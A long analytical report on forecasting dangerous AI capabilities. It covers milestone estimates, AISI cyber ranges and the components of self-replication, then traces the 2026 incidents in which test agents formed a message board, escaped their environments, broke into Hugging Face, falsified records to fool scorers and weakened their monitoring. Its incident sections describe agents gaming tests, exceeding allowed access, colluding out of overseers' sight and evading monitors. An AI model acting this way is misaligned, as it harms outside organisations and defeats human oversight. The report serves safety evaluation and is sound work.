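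The evidence that recovery is improving is weaker. Sinha and colleagues found that models that reason before answering are less prone to repeat their own earlier mistakes. But in *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, the reasoning versions of models noticed fewer faults than the ordinary versions, changed their plans more often and recovered no better. Training helped in a study by Hu and colleagues, who trained an open model, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, on 8,577 examples of successful recovery. The share of its own errors that it noticed rose from 19.9% to 35.2%, while an equal amount of training on runs without errors raised it only to 23.6%. The model trained on recovery also improved on tasks from a clean start, from 9.2% to 24.5%.

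Complete recovery improved far less. When the trained model took over right after the error, its success rate rose from 1.2% to 4.7%, and when it took over 20 or more steps later, it never finished a task. None of these studies follows one family of models through several generations, so nobody can yet extrapolate recovery rates the way METR extrapolates time horizons. A forecaster who wants to allow for a jump from better recovery has to guess how much of the missing ability better software or training could supply. The tenfold gain from a recovery procedure suggests that it could be a large share.

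## Whether partial results in tests predict complete success

Forecasts of dangerous abilities usually have to rely on tests that no model has yet passed, and long tasks cost too much to run thousands of times to find a rare success. Evaluators therefore score partial progress and then have to decide what those scores imply about success on the whole task.

### Milestones and human help

In 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed four methods, each a fallback for when the one before it produces no estimate. *Analyzing DeepMind's Probabilistic Methods* describes them:

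1. Run the whole task several times and count the successes.
2. If there are none, divide the task into milestones that the agent has to reach in a fixed order. Start the agent at each milestone as though it had completed the earlier ones, and multiply the success rates.
3. If the agent can't pass a milestone, let a human expert help. Whenever the agent is about to act, sample several possible actions and rank them by the probability the model gives them. The expert picks the first one that would make progress.
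4. If that fails too, take a solution written by a human and calculate the chance that the model would have produced exactly that text.

In the third method, picking the i-th action multiplies the estimate by 1/(i(i + 1)), which is 1/2 for the first action, 1/6 for the second and 1/12 for the third. The fourth method gives only a lower bound, because it counts only one solution.

Testing milestones separately provides more information from the same amount of computing. Suppose a task has two milestones and the agent passes each of them 5% of the time, so it completes the task once in 400 attempts. An evaluator who makes 100 complete attempts will probably see no successes, and about 95 of the attempts will end at the first milestone and provide no information about the second. If the evaluator instead makes 100 attempts at each milestone, about five should succeed at each. Multiplying the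 two success rates gives an estimate of the completion rate with 9.5 times less variance than the estimate from complete attempts.

To find out whether such estimates are right, Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities*, used ten tasks that GPT-4o or GPT-3.5 could sometimes complete. Each had between two and eight milestones. The researchers ran every task 100 times from start to finish and every milestone 100 times, and graded the complete runs in two ways. One required the right value at every milestone, in order. The other looked only at the final answer. These are six of the ten tasks:

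| Task | Milestone estimate | True success, every milestone in order | True success, final answer only | Estimate from human help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modify and rerun a program | 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 0.8% |
| Scavenger hunt through folders | 39% | 46% | 79% | 0.4% |
| Volume of freon | 56% | 58% | 91% | 0.2% |
| Analyse food sales | 77% | 73% | 95% | 5.5% |
| Fibonacci calculation | 25% | 27% | 29% | 1.7% |
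| Keep doubling a number | 95% | 96% | 96% | 0.4% |

The estimate was good on all but one task when the agent had to pass the milestones in order. But when only the final answer counted, the true success rate was above the estimate's 97.5% confidence interval on seven of ten tasks. Grading only the final answer is the relevant method for a dangerous task, since an intruder can take over a network without passing the milestones in order.

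The estimates from human help were far worse. The model almost never failed the last task, which is trivial, but the method halves the estimated chance of success at each choice, even when the model's first suggestion is correct. Eight correct choices in a row therefore give an estimate of (1/2)⁸, or 0.4%.

### Why multiplying milestones goes wrong

Milestone estimates are too low mainly because a task often has solutions that the evaluator didn't list. An agent may complete the milestones in a different order, skip one, or guess its result. In one of the ten tasks, a model that had failed the earlier milestones could still pass a later one by guessing, with a one-in-twelve chance. In another, the researchers expected a calculation in kilometres per hour, but the model used marathons per hour.

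The error grows with the number of milestones. Suppose the agent passes each of four milestones 30% of the time by the expected route, and when that fails, it finds another way 30% of the time. Its real chance of passing each milestone is then 51%. Multiplying the measured rates gives a 0.8% chance of finishing, but the true chance is 6.8%, about eight times higher. With eight such milestones, it is about 70 times higher. This bias is dangerous because it makes the agent look less capable than it is, and an evaluator might reasonably call 0.8% negligible.

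The estimate also depends on the starting point. For the same model on the first task in the table, two starting points gave estimates that differed by a factor of 43. Only seven of 100 runs passed the first milestone, all with poor work that made the next milestone harder. Restarting from those seven gave the estimate of 0.1%. Restarting from a human-written solution gave 4.3%, more than four times the true rate of 1% for runs that passed every milestone in order.

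Component tests can also overstate a model's ability, because doing each part separately is easier than working out which parts a problem needs. *Solving Every Step Is Not Enough* (2026) describes this composition gap in mathematics. When models attempted whole problems unaided, the answer to a given milestone, or intermediate step, appeared in only 14 to 17% of attempts, compared with 4 to 5% for answers taken from unrelated problems. A model must solve every milestone to pass the component test, so the test gets stricter when its designer divides a problem into more milestones.

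For current models, an average score over steps reveals little about success on whole tasks. In *Multi-step SWE* (2026), a test of agents that keep building on their own code, Claude Opus 5.5 passed 56.8% of the steps but completed only 18.5% of the attempts. If every task had been equally hard, it would have completed 56% of the tasks at least once in four attempts at each, but it completed only 32%. Most of the successes came from a minority of tasks, and 38 of the 69 tasks were never completed by any model. An average step score of 57% can therefore come from a model that reliably finishes some tasks and has no chance at others.

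In their longer account, Højmark and colleagues advise against using any of these methods except complete runs for critical decisions. They make an exception for a narrow class of tasks with only one sensible route. For example, to set up a Bitcoin wallet, an agent has to download the software, create the wallet and then generate an address. Milestones should be more precise than complete runs for such tasks. Few dangerous tasks have steps in such a fixed order, and the hardest part of some is choosing the route.

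### What a sheet of failures can rule out

Sometimes a model fails at every milestone too. Phuong and colleagues gave two early Gemini models the task of implementing a research paper, and each model failed all ten unaided runs at each of four milestones. From this, the researchers estimated that the chance of completing the task in one trial was below one in 2,700.

That sounds safe, but a system in use may make many attempts. Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026), in *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, showed that the risk from repeated attempts depends on what the agent loses when it fails. If each of k milestones has a small chance p of success, the chance of finishing within B tries is roughly

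B × pᵏ if every failure sends the agent back to the start

(Bp)ᵏ / k! if the agent keeps every milestone it has passed

The second formula holds only when Bp is small. If each of four milestones has a 1% chance of success per try, an agent that starts over on every try has about a one-in-a-million chance of finishing within 100 tries. An agent that keeps its progress has a 1.8% chance, which is about 18,000 times higher.

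For the Gemini results, if failures erase all progress, ten failures at each milestone are enough to show, with 97.5% confidence, that the chance of completion stays under 1% for at least 169 tries, or 185 by a more exact calculation. If the agent keeps its progress, the same failures support this conclusion for only 10 tries. An escape attempt that leads the developer to wipe the system and start again is closer to the first case, while an intruder who keeps a foothold in a network between attempts is closer to the second.

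Stronger assurances can require a great deal of testing. To show that an agent has less than one chance in 10,000 of finishing four milestones within a million tries, an evaluator needs about 1,200 failures and no successes if failures erase all progress. If the agent keeps its progress, the evaluator needs 16 million failures and no successes.

These guarantees also assume that there is no other route, that the agent doesn't improve between attempts, and that the evaluator's prepared starting points are no harder than the situations the agent will actually reach. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues point out that the tests don't verify any of these assumptions. Højmark and colleagues found that alternative routes were common even on tasks designed to have few, which gives reason to doubt the first assumption.

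### The 32-step range

AISI's simulated intrusion, The Last Ones, is one of the few tests with public partial scores from both before and after the first complete success. The agent starts without login credentials and has to reach a protected database in a network of about 20 machines, divided into four sections. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) explains that the intrusion's 32 steps are grouped into nine milestones, which are used to track partial progress.

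Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, averaged 16 steps on The Last Ones and never finished. In April, Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished 3 of 10 runs. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10. That version also solved Cooling Tower, the industrial simulation that the first version had failed to solve, in 3 of 10 runs. GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, and in 3 of 10 according to AISI's later figures. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance*.

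A model that finishes 3 of 10 runs could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the differences between these models are less certain than they look.

The product rule makes a clear prediction here. If all 32 steps are equally hard and the first error ends the run, the average number of steps completed is

p + p² + p³ + … + p³² = p(1 − p³²)/(1 − p)

A model that averages 16 steps needs a success rate of about 95.3% per step. At that rate, Opus 4.6 should already have been finishing about 22% of its runs.

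Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs. If the rule were right, that would happen by luck 9% of the time, which isn't enough to reject it, but five other models had also failed. GPT-5.4 had ten runs at the full budget of 100 million tokens, and Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex had five each. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* roughly indicates how far such models got. GLM-5.2, a model whose parameters anyone can download, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, and AISI found that it got about as far as Opus 4.5. Under the rule, an average of 11 steps corresponds to a 7.5% chance of finishing. If that figure held for all five models, the chance that all 40 runs, including the ten by Opus 4.6, would fail to finish was under 1%.

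The rule probably fails because the first error doesn't end a run. AISI found that models kept making progress as their token budget grew, all the way up to the limit, so an agent that makes a mistake can usually try something else. At the opposite extreme, errors might cost only tokens. The agent would then keep every step it had completed, and each step would use up a random amount of the budget. (The figures below assume that these amounts follow an exponential distribution.)

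| Model | Average steps | Complete runs if the first error is fatal | Complete runs if errors cost only tokens | Actual complete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 | 22% | 0.03% | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 | 46% | 3% | 3 of 10 |

The second rule explains why Opus 4.6 never finished, but it makes three successes by Mythos Preview very unlikely. The first rule is compatible with the Mythos result but fits the earlier models' results poorly.

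A bottleneck fits better. An agent that always got stuck at step 16 would average 16 and never finish. One that failed at the first step in half its runs and finished the rest would also average 16, so the average alone isn't enough to distinguish them. If three Mythos runs completed all 32 steps and the overall average was 22, the other seven must have averaged about 18, only slightly further than Opus 4.6 got. This weakly suggests that some runs got past a difficult stretch in the second half and then completed everything after it, though the seven unfinished runs could also have stopped at very different places.

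AISI's published averages don't show which steps held the models back. AISI also warns that a model may stall because it lacks the technical skill for a particular step or because it can't keep a long plan going. More technical training would mainly help with the first problem.

Average scores showed models advancing through the attack, from about 11 steps in November 2025 to 16 in February 2026. A straight line through those two points reaches 32 steps towards the end of 2026, so a forecaster using it could have been eight months late. The first complete run came in April, because a model can sometimes finish all 32 steps even when its average is lower. The product rule would have predicted complete runs in February, two months too early.

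Scores on The Last Ones were also a poor guide to success on Zero Energy, the harder range that followed it, because Zero Energy required original security research and The Last Ones didn't. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score on The Last Ones but never solved Zero Energy. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the two Astra models that solved it formed hypotheses, designed experiments and built their own tools. AISI said that none of its earlier ranges had produced this kind of behaviour.

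### Arguments from a missing component

Evaluators don't need to estimate the chance of complete success if they can show that a model lacks something the task requires. The chance of completing a task is never higher than the chance of completing its least likely necessary component, no matter how the components are related. If a plan requires passing an identity check and the model can't pass one, the plan fails regardless of how good the model is at everything else.

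AISI used this reasoning for self-replication, in which an AI system makes copies of itself that spread across the internet. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023) had already treated this as a combination of abilities, defining a system capable of it as one that can make money, buy computing power with it, install itself on new machines, and change strategy when something fails. AISI's *RepliBench* divides self-replication into four similar components: obtaining the model's own weights, obtaining money or computing power, installing itself on new machines, and keeping control of them. AISI worked backwards from successful replication, asking what each stage required, until it reached skills small enough to test. This produced 86 tasks in 20 groups.

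In 15 of the 20 groups, the best model had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On the hardest versions, that was true in 9 groups. Models were good at renting servers and handling cryptocurrency, and they sometimes persuaded simulated people to give them money. They never passed a bank-style identity check, which required a convincing selfie and a matching photograph of a fake identity card. They also struggled to set up copies that would keep running and to get weights past realistic security.

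AISI concluded that "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate". It did not claim that a model which passes every task could replicate. Failed tasks are therefore evidence that a model is safe for now. Once a model passes every task, replication as a whole may be easy for it, or it may still be unable to combine the component skills, and another test has to determine which.

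The argument also applies equally whether a model lacks five necessary skills or only one, since it can't replicate in either case. A safety case that reports only this conclusion would look equally strong in both cases, although a single new release could overturn it in the second. AISI expected later models to score substantially higher on the identity check, because image generation had improved since it ran the test.

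A component may also be necessary only when a system acts alone. For example, a person with a real passport can pass the identity check for it. The 2023 definition left out stealing the weights because someone else might leak them first. If they were leaked, an argument that relied on the model's inability to steal them would fail, even though the model had not changed.

A low score doesn't always mean a skill is missing. In AISI's tests, some models claimed to have completed tasks without doing anything. Others noticed that they were in a simulation and refused to continue, or ignored parts of a task that seemed unethical. A low token limit can also reduce scores. Under AISI's usual limit of 2.5 million tokens, GPT-5.5 did not fully succeed on one of AISI's six longest cyber tasks. When AISI removed the limit, the model solved that task on every attempt. AISI's *More compute, more capability*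 reports that raising such limits also changes how fast the leading models appear to improve.

Google DeepMind applied the idea of a bottleneck to human attackers, asking where help from AI would matter most to them. *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI* (2025) analysed more than 12,000 real attempts to use AI in cyberattacks and assembled a set of typical attacks. It then used records of real breaches from Mandiant, Google's security firm, to look for the stages that hold attackers back, so that tests and defences could concentrate on them.

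This is a sensible way to study misuse, because a criminal stuck at one stage benefits even from a model that can do only that stage. It is less informative about an autonomous agent, whose bottlenecks may be elsewhere. Keeping track of a plan for 20 hours is routine for a professional intruder, but it may be what stops a model.

### How wide a safety margin has to be

AI companies use capability thresholds to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. A safety margin is the distance between the threshold and the weaker test result at which the company starts to act. It has to cover the time until the next test, the time needed to build the safeguards, and any underestimate of the model's abilities.

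The wording of a threshold affects how much margin it leaves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one company's definitions of two thresholds. The threshold for AI research is a model capable of "fully automating the research, development, and deployment of frontier models" that pose severe risks. A model that did nearly all of this work but still needed a person at one stage would not meet that definition, so a developer who waited for the threshold would not act until the last component was in place. The threshold for cyberattacks requires only that the model give a moderately skilled person material help, which a model can do long before it can attack anyone alone. Neither definition specifies how far below the threshold the company should act.

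The arithmetic of long tasks shows how large the distance might need to be. Assume a constant hazard rate and time horizons that double every four months, which would take success from 5% to 50% in about eight months. Going back four months then squares the success rate. If safeguards have to be ready when a model succeeds 5% of the time, the developer has to act at these levels:

| Notice needed | Success rate at which to act | Average steps completed on a task of 32 equal steps |
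|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 9.7 |
| 4 months | 0.25% | 4.8 |
| 8 months | 1 in 160,000 | 2.2 |
| 12 months | 1 in 26 billion | 0.9 |

No evaluator could measure a success rate of 1 in 160,000 by running a long task from start to finish, so if the rise is this steep, an alarm that gives eight months' notice has to depend on partial results. Results from the range suggest that this is more practical than the last column implies. Going by that column, evaluators would have to raise the alarm over a model that completes two of 32 steps, but Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps on the range without finishing once.

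On the gentler curve that fits METR's averages, which uses one slope for all models, getting eight months' notice would mean acting when the success rate is about 1.6%. An evaluator could detect that rate with a few hundred runs. Whether complete runs can give early warning therefore depends on the shape of the curve for the particular task, and for most dangerous tasks nobody knows that shape in advance.

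A developer can instead track the component skills and act when only one necessary skill is still missing. This does not require a success rate for the whole task. The drawback is false alarms, since the final skill may take years to develop, and a company that imposes expensive safeguards in the meantime will be under pressure to drop them. The rule also requires a complete list of the components, which AISI could not have written for Zero Energy.

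Defenders may have a second period in which to prepare for harms caused by people misusing a model. AISI found that the best downloadable models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on its cyber tests. A company can restrict a closed model while defenders use it to find weaknesses, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. When a closed model first passes a test, defenders could therefore have a few months before a comparable model is available without safeguards. AISI cautions that the gap may change.

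All these margins shrink if the test understates ability. AISI noted that better software, larger budgets or a human guiding the agent could each have improved the results on Zero Energy. The later version of Mythos Preview also showed that an estimate can go out of date between versions of the same model. On Højmark and colleagues' program-modification task, the milestone estimate was 0.1% when the true rate was 3%. Under a constant hazard, a model needs about four months of progress to improve that much. On their scavenger hunt, the gap between 39% and 79% corresponds to about eight months, as much as the rise from 5% to 50%.

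## Whether weaker versions came before the incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents repeatedly broke into the systems of real organisations without permission. In most of the known cases, the agents were in a test or a training run, and nobody had told them to attack an outsider. If weak versions of a dangerous behaviour come before strong ones, some should have appeared in the months before the worst of these incidents. Several did, but people found many of them only after the worst incidents, too late for them to serve as warnings.

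### When each incident happened and when people learned of it

The worst incident was an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Between 11 and 13 July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and copied four private collections of the company's code. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to work in isolation, had shared more than 70,000 messages and files on a message board they had made. About 700 of them joined the attack.

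Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. According to OpenAI's August technical report, the company contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected its data. Three days later, OpenAI found evidence that the intruder was probably its own agents.

Most of the other dates below come from Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026).

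| Incident | Occurred | Became known |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models break into three organisations during tests | From April | 30 July |
| Google's Gemini breaks into three companies during a test | May | Confirmed 18 September |
| Agents try to hack a Canadian government site and apparently fail | 28 May and 9 June | 28 September |
| An OpenAI agent gets into Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June | 24 September |
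| An OpenAI model spends from a cryptocurrency wallet nobody gave it | 26 June | Mid-October |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 16 July, traced to OpenAI on 20 July |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 sends Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder | 18 July | 9 October |
| Agents probe Epoch AI's live website | 20 October | 16 November |
| An AI hacking tool takes customer data from WorkOS, a software company | From 25 October | Noticed 30 October |

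The incidents in the first five rows all began before the attack on Hugging Face. The public didn't know about any of them at the time, and often the developer didn't either. Anthropic found its three cases by searching more than 141,000 test runs. Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI published four June incidents in October and hadn't discovered three of them until August or September. By then its public list had 19 entries, most of them from May or June.

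These incidents varied a lot in severity. The wallet held only tokens on a test network, according to *OpenAI rivela altri quattro incidenti* (2026). In another of the June cases, a model that needed five figures from a public dashboard broke into the organisation's internal systems and downloaded 147,451 rows of private data, but still got all five answers wrong.

Some developers were also slow to disclose what they had found. Google confirmed the Gemini breaches only after a newspaper asked about them. From mid-May, OpenAI's agents took over a German wiki for programmers and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits. OpenAI knew about this for weeks before outside researchers published the story. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the case was "similar to the ones we'd shared". Yudkowsky and Soares had predicted that each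 new warning would seem like old news, and OpenAI gave that as its reason for not disclosing this one.

The list also overstates the number of independent cases. The Anthropic, Google and Meta breaches all took place in tests run by Irregular, the company behind *CyScenarioBench*. Irregular said that the Meta case, which became public on 5 August, involved the same test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A setup error had given Meta's model internet access, so it could carry out the second half of an escape without being able to break out first.

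The last two rows of the table show that incidents continued after the lessons of July were public, and that they also happened outside the large developers. The tool that entered WorkOS belonged to a security researcher, who told the company that the intrusion was accidental and that he had deleted the data. Origo's *Kiszabadult a tesztkörnyezetéből egy mesterséges intelligencia, majd hackertámadást hajtott végre* (2026) adds that nobody has yet publicly explained how the tool got out of its test environment. The agents on Epoch AI's site were part of another company's experiment with a deliberately impossible task, according to AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт* (2026).

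### The two months before the attack on Hugging Face

The July attack has the best-documented history, which includes what optimists mean by a weak version. On 8 May, during training, an OpenAI agent had to fill in a spreadsheet using documents on the internet, which it wasn't allowed to access. It tried to get around the restriction and failed.

Four days later another agent left a note on an internal service, asking whether any other agent had a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the notes grew into the first message board. By 26 May, agents had reached the internet without permission, partly by using information from the board. People at OpenAI began to notice around then.

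| Warning | Date | Days before the breach | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| A team sees an agent using the board, and forbidden internet access | About 26 May | 46 | In early July, the heads of incident response still didn't know what the board meant |
| A monitoring tool flags suspicious activity in the research network | 27 June | 14 | On-call staff trace it to a hacking test and decide that the test needn't stop |
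| An internal service fails, and staff find that agents had taken control of it | 5 July | 6 | Staff rebuild the service and block the known routes, and tests resume on 7 July |

So OpenAI had three chances to act. OpenAI's report concedes that some of the early signals could have led to an earlier response.

The third warning did lead staff to close the routes the agents had used. But just after midnight on 8 July, agents were on the internet again, and by that afternoon they had a new message board. The agents still tended to look for routes, and the tests still contained impossible tasks that gave them a reason to.

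The breach came 64 days after the failed attempt of 8 May. Time horizons have been doubling about every four months, so they would have grown by about half a doubling in that time. Under the constant-hazard rule, that would raise a 5% success rate to only about 12%. Ordinary progress in skill therefore seems too slow to explain the change. Practice is a more plausible explanation, because the research model that did most of the damage had been in training while the first board was running. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) notes that training sometimes rewarded agents for breaking the rules. One agent got into the program it was supposed to recreate, copied it and received full credit.

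Almost everything in this history comes from OpenAI. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at its offices, but the training incidents in May were outside the agreed scope, and nearly all the transcripts they read dated from 7 July or later. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, though they say it took out nothing important without a note in the text. A commenter on the LessWrong forum's version of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, called these terms extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access that American air-crash investigators get. The independent check therefore covers the attack itself better than the weeks that matter most for early warning.

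### Whether anyone had seen the parts separately

An outsider trying to predict the attack could have looked for its ingredients, including hacking skill, a way out of the test environment, a tendency to break rules to pass a test, and cooperation between agents.

The ability to carry out intrusions was public knowledge, since AISI had published results on simulated intrusions all year. The willingness to break rules had shown up in June, when METR reported more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than it had recorded for any other model. GPT-5.6 Sol was one of the two models in the July attack on Hugging Face, which the agents carried out largely to find out how their own test was scored.

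Earlier models had also exceeded their instructions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 21 cases from Anthropic's own reports, 13 involving Mythos Preview, 7 Opus 4.7 and 1 Opus 4.6. These numbers can't show a trend, because they depend on how much Anthropic chose to publish about each model, and METR warns that companies may have missed or withheld much worse cases. OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026) describes a similar problem among ordinary users, in which developers lost files and whole databases to an agent that had no permission to delete them. This incident record is dated 12 July, when the attack on Hugging Face was already under way.

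Outsiders were less likely to know about cooperation than about the other ingredients. OpenAI's staff had seen the message board in May, but the public first heard of it after the attack.

Commenters on LessWrong disagreed about how much of this anyone had foreseen. One had barely reacted to the attack because it seemed predictable. Another asked to see a prediction made beforehand. The first admitted they had none, but listed two precedents. Mythos Preview had broken out of a test environment in April, although its testers had asked it to, and METR had reported the cheating in June. The commenter wrote that "the conjunction was a matter of time", but acknowledged that this was easy to say in retrospect.

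The challenger knew of only one advance prediction, by Seth Herd, in a post that described future AI as "a country of alien idiots in a datacenter". A commenter who took up his phrase expected people to deploy such systems with too little foresight and too few safeguards, and mayhem to follow. Predicting this kind of event is much easier than predicting which skills will combine, in which company and when. The challenger then asked for predictions of future embarrassments, and the first commenter promised a list but said that writing to journalists and policymakers came first.

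Experts were also surprised. Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR investigators, titled her personal account *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and described the attack as a major warning shot that might be the last.

Anyone making predictions could look for abilities that have appeared separately but not yet together. The agents in the July attack did not need to persuade a human. That summer, during an AISI test, Anthropic's Mythos 5 invented identities to pressure a real software maintainer into accepting malicious code. Anthropic said it was very hard to make the model stop, even after telling it that it was dealing with real people. An attack that combined this kind of deception with the cooperation between agents seen in July should surprise fewer people than the July attack did.

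### Steady escalation, or a combination few foresaw

On one reading, the trouble built up steadily and gave usable warnings. The order of events supports this, since agents failed to escape, then escaped, then took over an internal service, then attacked another company. Later evidence from OpenAI also supports this reading. OpenAI reviewed the models' written reasoning and measured an increase in cheating over the training runs that led to the July models. In one of those runs, agents had also increasingly probed systems that were off limits.

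In a third measurement, a monitor counting every unauthorised message could easily have missed the trend. The overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents hardly changed during training, while the rate of serious cases, such as agents sharing data they shouldn't have, rose sharply. This is the reverse of the problem with all-or-nothing scores, because here the broad measure hid the change.

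The other reading is that there were several separate warnings, and hardly anyone expected them to combine. OpenAI's report is closer to this reading, as it attributes what happened to a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, models trained to persist for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew the models away from their goal.

At least one agent would probably have found a way out even if each had only a small chance. No model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the test, so about one task in five may have been impossible. Those tasks made up 93% of the ones agents discussed on the board. OpenAI had trained the research model to be persistent, and agents had been leaving one another messages since May. The test launched tens of thousands of agents. If only 10,000 had taken part, with a fifth of them facing impossible tasks, and each of those had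 a one in a thousand chance of finding a way out, the chance that at least one would succeed would have been about 86%.

The best evidence for the second reading comes from Wijk and colleagues, who found that the agents together reached milestones none could have reached alone, often because some risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the rest. When one agent found a way forward, hundreds of others could start from there. Even careful testing of a single agent would have understated what the group could do.

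The first reading fits what OpenAI could have known in June, and the second fits what outsiders could have known. Outsiders had evidence of hacking skill and cheating, but not of the message board or the earlier escapes, so they would have had to guess much more than a forecaster with OpenAI's logs.

Hindsight makes any such warning look clearer than it was. Mills (2026), in *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents*, reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were going through a huge backlog of possible cases. If only a handful of those led to anything serious, most alarms like the one on 27 June would have been followed by nothing serious, and the on-call staff's decision looks less careless. Nobody has published the figures needed to tell. California argues in a lawsuit that OpenAI should have known better. YAC News' *California says OpenAI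 lost control of its AI agents* (2026) reports the state's claim that the company lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before July. The state has yet to prove this.

METR has since called for independent investigations into the root causes of such incidents. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, it wants investigators to determine, among other things, whether the behaviour emerged suddenly.

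### What developers changed

OpenAI acted quickly from 20 July, when it stopped the hacking test. By 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the family of research models behind the attack. On 25 July it stopped training and running the model responsible and models derived from it.

In August, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in remarks quoted on the blog thezvi that the company had paused training of its next model, Astra, for two weeks. He said it was also holding back a larger training run until new safeguards were in place, and had moved a lot of computing power to alignment research and monitoring. On 28 September the company delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model, though better at completing tasks, had acted without authorisation. In this case a weaker version gave warning, as hoped. Researchers raised concerns, and the company held the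 model back from the public.

The most useful change may be a new rule for alarms. In June, staff needed a reason to stop a test. Now OpenAI expects them to pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false. OpenAI also has software that checks the models' reasoning for signs of trouble, and says it would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That is far less warning than the 46 days offered by the sighting in May, but it would be more useful if staff acted on it, because nobody passed on the May sighting.

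This kind of monitoring depends on models revealing their intentions in their reasoning, and in 2026 they often did. The model that used the cryptocurrency wallet first considered whether it had permission. It concluded that it could use the wallet because the information needed to open it was public, then considered the ethics again after spending the money.

In preliminary results, OpenAI also found that the instructions and software it uses in its products can cut the models' tendency to compromise outside systems to less than 1% of its level in the tests. A hundredfold reduction in the 700 attackers would still have left seven, and one agent's discovery can be enough to cause an incident. ABC Audio's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reports that in early October, after many of these changes, two OpenAI agents weakened the company's own monitoring during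 routine coding work.

Disclosure also improved. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes OpenAI's new process for reporting safety problems inside the company. Anthropic said it was changing its training after the false police tip, and that its newer models were less likely than Mythos 5 to take such destructive actions. These claims all come from the companies that made the models.

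### Agents that wanted to pass a test

None of the incidents in the table was an attempt to seize power. The agents in July were trying to pass a hacking test. A Hugging Face employee who helped write the company's report told Fortune (2026) that the intruder "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

The attack was also unnecessary for the agents' own purposes. Within hours of setting up the board, they had worked out how to produce the answer to any task in the test. They didn't use this method because they believed the scoring system would check how they had obtained their answers, and their search for a way around that check led them to Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues understand that no such check existed. The July attack is therefore good evidence that careless agents will give warning, but it is weak evidence about whether patient agents would.

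Many of the agents researched ways to alter the records of their own work. About 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained at least one falsified entry, though all the falsification was on a small scale. The agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to hide anything from human reviewers. They discussed their plans in writing on an OpenAI server, but the company didn't connect its agents with the attack until a week after it ended.
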